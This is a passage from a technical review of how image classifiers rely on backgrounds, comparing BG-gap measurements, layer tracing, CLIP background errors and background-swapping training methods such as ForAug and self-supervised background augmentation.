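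Of those 32.4 points, 12.2 are lost when the object is placed on a new background from its own class, and the other 20.2 are the BG-gap. Some of the photographs that the network gets wrong on a same-class background may have needed their original scene, but rough edges and damaged objects could also have caused the errors. These errors are therefore weak evidence that the network needed the background. Li leaves out classifiers whose scores change from pasting alone for much the same reason.

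Black backgrounds give a different estimate. They lower the first network's accuracy by 22.7 points, and random scenery lowers it by another 9.7. On balance, the network labels nearly a tenth of the photographs correctly with no scenery but incorrectly with the wrong scenery. The new background caused those errors, so they don't show that the network needed the old one. A black background can cause errors too, but it can't suggest a particular habitat.

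The result for each object also depends partly on which background it happens to receive. Suppose every photograph had a 35% chance of being misclassified on a random background. A single draw would put about 35% of them in the two "required" categories, even though each would be classified correctly on most backgrounds. Only about 0.5% would be misclassified on all five of five independent draws. Some photographs are much harder than others, so repeated draws would remove fewer photographs from these categories than in this example, but they would separate objects that are nearly always misclassified from those that happened to receive one bad background.

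Both alternative comparisons suggest that this network needs the background for closer to a fifth of the photographs than a third. That estimate is for a network with limited training. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set loses 12.2 points of accuracy on black backgrounds and has a BG-gap of 14.3 points. For the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the BG-gap is only 6.0 points.

Taesiri and colleagues report a far lower figure, 3.25%. With the best zoom, ViT-B/32 can classify 98.75% of whole photographs and 95.50% of those with a blacked-out background, and they treat the difference as the share that needs the background. But a photograph counts as classified if any one of many zooms gives a correct label, so lucky answers make the figure too low. With the standard crop, the same network scores 81.89% and 71.78%, a difference of 10.1 points. Neither this difference nor the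 35% applies to photographs in general, because the networks, classes and fillers all differ.

### Following the background through the network

All of these tests change the picture and record the classifier's final prediction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, instead trace the background's effect through the network's layers. They use pairs of ImageNet-9 pictures that show the same object, one with a background from the object's class and one with a background from a random class.

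The method runs both pictures through the same network. At one layer, it replaces the values at the background's positions in the first run with the values from the second, then lets the first run continue to the end. The researchers repeat this separately at each layer and calculate how much of the background's effect the replacement removes:

share removed = (score with own-class background − score after the replacement) / (score with own-class background − score with random background)

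The scores are for the class the network chose with the own-class background. Suppose the score for "bird" is 8 with the own-class background and 5 with the random one. If replacing the values at an early layer gives 5.3, the replacement has removed 90% of the 3-point difference. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, it has removed only 10%.

In most pairs, the share eventually falls to 20% or less and stays there for at least three layers, which the researchers call "evidence lock-in". This occurred in 83.8% of the ImageNet-9 pairs for ResNet-50 and 87.1% for ViT-B/16, typically about two thirds of the way through the network. By then, changing the background's own positions no longer undoes its effect, because the information has spread to other positions, including the object's. On other datasets, replacing a wider area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

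These percentages don't measure how many photographs depend on their background. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the random background lowered the score by at least 0.5, so the background mattered in every pair they kept. The predicted class didn't have to change, so the study shows that the background influenced the score, but not that the classifier needed the background.

Wang and Lu's result makes it harder to separate object from background inside a network. They found that evidence from the background can leave its original positions, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* found that evidence from the object can reach positions outside the box. A late layer's values at the cow's position may therefore contain information about the pasture. Changing the picture before the network processes it is a safer way to remove the pasture's influence completely.

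## Which classifiers rely on background less, and does training change it?

Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones generally lose less accuracy when the background changes, although they also recognise more photographs from the background alone. Training can reduce this drop in accuracy further. Networks trained on objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds do much better on pasted pictures, but there is less evidence that they rely less on the background in ordinary photographs.

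### Why better classifiers get more from backgrounds and lose less without them

Two studies reported both trends in 2020. Sehwag and colleagues tested 32 networks. MobileNetV3 labelled 76.5% of the unmodified photographs correctly, and 0.93% when white covered the object. Wide ResNet-50-2 scored 81.7% and 2.28%, and EfficientNet-B1 scored 83.6% and 3.78%. However, more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background was switched to white or a texture.

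The five ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues list show roughly the same pattern. From the least to the most accurate network, ImageNet accuracy rises from 67.9% to 80.0% and accuracy on tiled backgrounds from 15.7% to 20.6%, while the BG-gap falls from 13.6 to 7.8 points. The networks in between don't follow this trend consistently. EfficientNet-B0 has the lowest accuracy on tiled backgrounds (11.9%), and ResNet-50 has the smallest BG-gap despite ranking third in ImageNet accuracy.

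The two trends are compatible because evidence from the scene counts against the object only when the object is visible and the scene suggests a different class. Suppose a network outputs "cow" if its evidence for "cow" is above 2 and also above its evidence for any other class. A weak network gets 1.5 from the cow and 1.8 from the pasture, while a strong one gets 4 and 2.5. Both label the whole photograph correctly because the evidence from cow and pasture adds up to more than 2. From the pasture alone, only the strong network is right, since 1.8 is below the threshold. If the cow is moved to a scene that supports another class as strongly as the pasture supported "cow", the strong network is still right, with 4 against 2.5, but the weak one is wrong, with 1.5 against 1.8.

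The strong network in this example gets more evidence from the background than the weak one does. It is more robust only because its evidence from the cow has grown even more.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute both trends to "expressive power", roughly the range of patterns a network can learn. But some of their most accurate networks had also trained on up to a billion images, so the extra data could explain the trends.

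*ForAug* allows a cleaner comparison of network sizes, because its networks all trained on ImageNet. This table shows its results on the composites by Fatima and colleagues, for centred objects 112 pixels wide:

| Network, from small to large within each family | ImageNet accuracy | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 73.2% | 56.9% | 16.3 |
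| ResNet-101 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% | 17.4 |
| Swin-Ti | 77.9% | 71.7% | 58.2% | 13.5 |
| Swin-S | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56.8% | 14.7 |
| ViT-S | 79.1% | 70.9% | 55.2% | 15.7 |
| ViT-B | 77.6% | 64.7% | 46.3% | 18.4 |
| ViT-L | 75.3% | 55.7% | 36.0% | 19.7 |

In all three families, the larger network loses more. The larger ViTs are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, probably because ImageNet is small for networks of that size, so they fit the 2020 trend of more accurate networks losing less. The larger ResNets and Swins don't fit it, since they are more accurate and still lose slightly more. But those differences are only about a point, and retraining the same network can change its scores by a similar amount. Size alone probably doesn't make a network rely less on the background.

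### Do larger CLIP models make fewer background errors?

In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 versions of CLIP and related models by how many of their errors came from the background. The method works like this:

1. The model divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A clustering algorithm sorts the patches into a few groups with similar numbers, so that patches of water, for example, tend to end up together.
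2. The program blocks the model's attention to one group in every layer and measures how much the match between the picture and the predicted label weakens. It repeats this for each group.
3. Each group's share of the total weakening becomes its importance, which gives a map of the picture.
4. A segmentation program outlines the object. The overlap of the map with the object and with the rest of the picture determines whether the error counts as a foreground or a background error.

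For the test, the researchers edited pictures of objects from 33 classes to show each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. They also made versions with other changes, such as smaller objects or a different viewpoint.

The measure is a share of a model's errors, so a model that makes half as many errors of every kind would get the same score. Multiplying it by the error rate gives the share of all pictures on which the model makes a background error. These three models trained on the same data and differ mainly in size:

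| Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Share of errors from the background | Background errors as a share of all pictures | Share of errors from the background, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% |

Model size made almost no difference to background errors on the ordinary-sized objects. Shrinking the objects roughly doubled the background's share of the errors for all three models, a much larger effect than the difference between any two models.

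Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as much as size, and that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Their evidence for the patches is mixed. Reducing patch width from 32 to 16 pixels cut the background's share of errors from 23.6% to 14.2% among models trained on the DataComp collection, but raised it from 14.0% to 15.6% among OpenAI's original CLIP models. When the objects were small, smaller patches helped in both groups.

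The measure also misses correct answers that depend on the background, like the water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the water. A larger model could use the background more in such cases without making more background errors.

### Why do ImageNet networks have smaller gaps?

Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller BG-gaps (6 to 14 points) than networks trained on the nine broad classes (13 to 22 points), but they could not explain the difference. For ResNet-50, the gaps were 6.0 and 14.3 points.

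One possible reason is that ImageNet has finer classes. A network that only has to output "bird" can do well using sky and branches, but telling 52 kinds of bird apart requires attention to the birds. To test this, the researchers chose 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks on the same photographs, labelled with all 144 classes or with the classes merged into 72, 36, 18 or 9. With 144 classes, the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine, and accuracy on the original pictures was lower.

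They also varied the number of training photographs from about 11,000 to 180,000, which is a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. With more photographs, accuracy rose on every version of the test pictures, but the gap hardly changed.

Neither test covers the full size of ImageNet or its hundreds of classes outside the nine groups. Xiao and colleagues suggest that photographs from those other classes might make the difference.

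A smaller gap between same-class and random-class accuracy isn't always an advantage. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and the nine-class one do almost equally well on random-class backgrounds, but the ImageNet network has a smaller gap because it does worse on same-class backgrounds, at 82.3% compared with 89.9%. The ImageNet-trained Wide ResNet-50-2 also has a smaller gap than its nine-class counterpart, even though it scores lower on both kinds of background.

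The scoring may explain part of this. If answers outside the nine groups, such as "lakeside", count as errors, they can lower an ImageNet network's score on same-class backgrounds and so narrow the gap. The test with 144 classes could not detect this effect, because all 144 belong to the nine groups.

### Training on random backgrounds

The most direct way to reduce reliance on background is to train on images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 objects with backgrounds from random classes. It scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original photographs when tested on random-class backgrounds, and 22.3 points higher on backgrounds from the next class on the list. Its accuracy was nearly the same on same-class and random-class backgrounds.

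The new network also did worse on the original photographs than the network trained on them. The network trained on originals scored 53.6% on random-class backgrounds, so the new one scored about 70.9%. The new network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions that contain the object, so it scored between about 67% and 75% on the originals. That is 11 to 19 points below the 86.0% scored by the network trained on originals. Some of this drop must come from losing a useful cue, and some probably comes from training only on objects with rough outlines and missing parts.

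Nothing else tested reduced the gap as much. Adversarial training, which was associated with greater background sensitivity on RIVAL10, didn't help here either.

### Changing backgrounds without labels

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) applied the idea to networks that, like SimCLR, learn without labels by matching two altered copies of one photograph. If both copies show a cow in the same pasture, a network can match them by the grass and learn little about the cow.

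They tried three changes, each applied to a small share of the copies. One replaces the background with plain grey, and another with the background of a different photograph. The third, called background swaps, also creates an extra picture that keeps the first copy's background but has part of an unrelated photograph in place of the object. The network has to represent this picture differently from the first copy, so matching by background leads to the wrong answer. A program trained without human annotations finds the objects.

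After this stage, the researchers trained a simple final layer on ordinary labelled photographs, without any background changes. These are the results for ResNet-50 with three learning methods and the longest training:

| Learning method | Background change | ImageNet accuracy, without and with the change | BG-gap, without and with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Swaps | 71.0%, 72.2% | 10.0, 4.4 |
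| BYOL | Random backgrounds | 73.8%, 74.8% | 9.1, 4.4 |
| SwAV | Random backgrounds | 74.9%, 76.1% | 11.4, 9.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose here, whereas it fell for the network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on composites. Training several times as long without changing the backgrounds did not consistently reduce the BG-gap, which fell by 1.1 points for MoCo-v2 but rose by 0.5 for SwAV and 2.5 for BYOL.

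The same changes hardly affected ImageNet accuracy in ordinary training with labels. The best result was 76.6%, compared with 76.4% without them, and training more than three times as long didn't improve it. The networks may still have used the background differently, since ordinary accuracy doesn't necessarily show this.

Learning to ignore backgrounds lowers accuracy when the label depends on the background. On Places-205, a collection of photographs labelled by type of place, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 25.8% for MoCo-v2 trained with background swaps and from 49.6% to 48.1% for SwAV trained with random backgrounds. BYOL lost 2.4 points with random backgrounds and 4.5 with grey ones.

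### Automated background swapping

Replacing backgrounds in training requires an outline of every object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this work by having a person mark the objects in only a few hundred pictures. Their method, published in June 2026, has six steps:

1. A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a coarse grid, such as 16 by 16 squares, and marks the squares that contain the object.
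2. A small network, the detector, learns from these pictures to mark the squares itself.
3. The detector processes the whole training set, and a program separates each object from its background.
4. An inpainting network fills the hole in each background.
5. For each new training picture, the program picks an object, then picks a class at random and takes a background from that class. It may resize, shift or rotate the object before pasting it.
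6. The classifier trains on these composites with the object's label.

Because step 5 picks the class at random, every kind of object appears equally often on every class's backgrounds. This works without background labels as long as each class has its own typical scenery.

The tests use datasets in which class and background are correlated in training but not in testing. Waterbirds, for example, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The tests measure overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the classifier gets wrong most often.

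| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, background swapping | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with no unusual combinations in training | 33.4% | 92.2% | 68.4% | 95.1% |
| *Spawrious*, one main background per dog breed, easy version | 89.1% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| *Spawrious*, one main background per dog breed, medium version | 34.5% | 72.5% | 80.8% | 91.5% |
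| *Spawrious*, two backgrounds per dog breed, hard version | 51.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| Spurious Vehicles, four kinds of car in four settings | 9.5% | 87.2% | 37.9% | 95.3% |

The method helps most when the training set has no exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, such as a waterbird on land. Several established methods give such exceptions more weight, so they do little without them. One of these, DFR, had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 90.7% with the exceptions and 15.1% without them. The closest competitor, an earlier method by Chang and colleagues, reached 79.1% without exceptions, using accurate outlines for every training picture.

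The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little, as filling the holes with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. The masks mattered more, especially if they cut off part of the object. Marking every square that contained even one pixel of the bird did little harm, but marking only the squares entirely inside the bird lowered accuracy sharply. *ForAug* found the same when it shrank or expanded its masks. For training, at least, a mask that includes some background is better than one that trims the object.

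Large pretrained models don't always avoid the problem. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group. It did much better on *Spawrious*, scoring 79.6% to 92.4%, perhaps because dog breed names are far more common in captions than the words "waterbird" and "landbird".

### ForAug

*ForAug* applies the same idea to all of ImageNet. A segmentation program called Grounded SAM receives a description such as "a sorrel, a type of horse" and proposes up to three masks per photograph. An inpainting network removes the masked area from the background. Six pretrained classifiers then help choose the best pair of object and background:

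score = ln(P_object) + ln(1 − P_background) + 2 · ln(1 − |r − 0.1|)

P_object is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the correct class when shown the object on grey, P_background is the same average for the background alone, and r is the object's area divided by the background's. A good pair has a recognisable object and a background that doesn't reveal the class. The last term discourages very large masks.

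Suppose one mask covers a whole horse, with probabilities of 0.8 for the object and 0.1 for the background, and an r of 0.3. Its score is −0.22 − 0.11 − 0.45 = −0.78. Another mask covers only the head, so the rest of the horse remains in the background. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an r of 0.1, it scores −0.51 − 0.51 − 0 = −1.02, so the program keeps the whole-horse mask.

During training, the program pastes each object at a random position on a background from any class and slightly blurs the object's edge. The pasted object's size depends on its size in its original photograph and on the size of the object that was removed from the background. Some training pictures are unmodified photographs, and their share changes during training.

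This mixing largely explains why *ForAug* avoids the loss of accuracy that Xiao and colleagues found. An early version that used only composites brought ViT-S to 68.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. Adding the original photographs raised accuracy to 81.2%. Removing the old objects from the backgrounds mattered even more. When the program pasted objects over complete photographs, accuracy was only 43.0%, probably because many pictures then contained a second object with a different label.

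In the final version, ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.5 points for ViT-B and 0.5 for ResNet-50, and stayed about the same for two transformers whose training already used heavily altered pictures. On the pictures by Fatima and colleagues, with centred objects 112 pixels wide, the difference in accuracy between objects on their own backgrounds and on random ones shrank from 18.4 to 10.0 points for ViT-B and from 16.3 to 13.5 for ResNet-50. Both networks also became more accurate on the objects' own backgrounds.

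### Do the gains carry over to ordinary photographs?

A network trained on composites has an advantage in a test made of composites, because it was trained on images with pasting flaws. If its score rises by 17 points, part of the gain may come from this advantage rather than from relying less on the background.

Comparing two kinds of composite removes much of this advantage. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on same-class backgrounds had just as much exposure to pasting, yet its BG-gap was 23.0 points. Exposure to pasting therefore can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared after training on random-class backgrounds.

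But the network could have learned only to ignore whatever lies beyond a pasted edge. That would close the BG-gap completely, yet the network could still rely on the pasture around a cow in an ordinary photograph, which has no pasted edge. Only tests on natural photographs can rule this out.

Roder and Schweighofer test only on pasted or generated pictures in their main experiments. Waterbirds is the least convincing case because its test pictures are made with the same kind of pasting as the method's training pictures. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 photographs, but most of those have typical backgrounds.

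Ryali and colleagues also tested on three collections of real photographs. ImageNet-v2 is a newer test set in the style of ImageNet. ObjectNet shows objects with varied backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Learning method and background change | Gain on ImageNet | Gain on ImageNet-v2 | Gain on ObjectNet | Gain on ImageNet-A |
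|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, swaps | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| BYOL, random backgrounds | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| SwAV, random backgrounds | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The gains are largest on ObjectNet, which is weak evidence that the networks rely less on familiar backgrounds. The networks make far more errors on ObjectNet, so they have more room to improve there. With swaps, MoCo-v2's errors fell by a similar proportion on ImageNet and ObjectNet, about 4%. Better recognition of rotated objects could also raise the ObjectNet score without any change in how the networks use backgrounds.

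*ForAug* has similar evidence, including a gain of 16.0 points for ViT-B on ImageNet-A. It also uses CounterAnimal, the most relevant set of natural photographs for this question, which shows animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. Training with *ForAug* narrowed the accuracy gap between the two types of background for the transformers, mostly by raising accuracy on the uncommon ones.

However, the two groups in CounterAnimal differ in more than their backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues found that a version of CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one. By their measure, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easier group and 7.26% in the harder one, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. The background would explain only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. Many of the other errors were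 confusions between similar animals, and some probably came from differences in pose. A network that is better at recognising animals in unusual poses could therefore narrow the difference while relying on the background as much as before.
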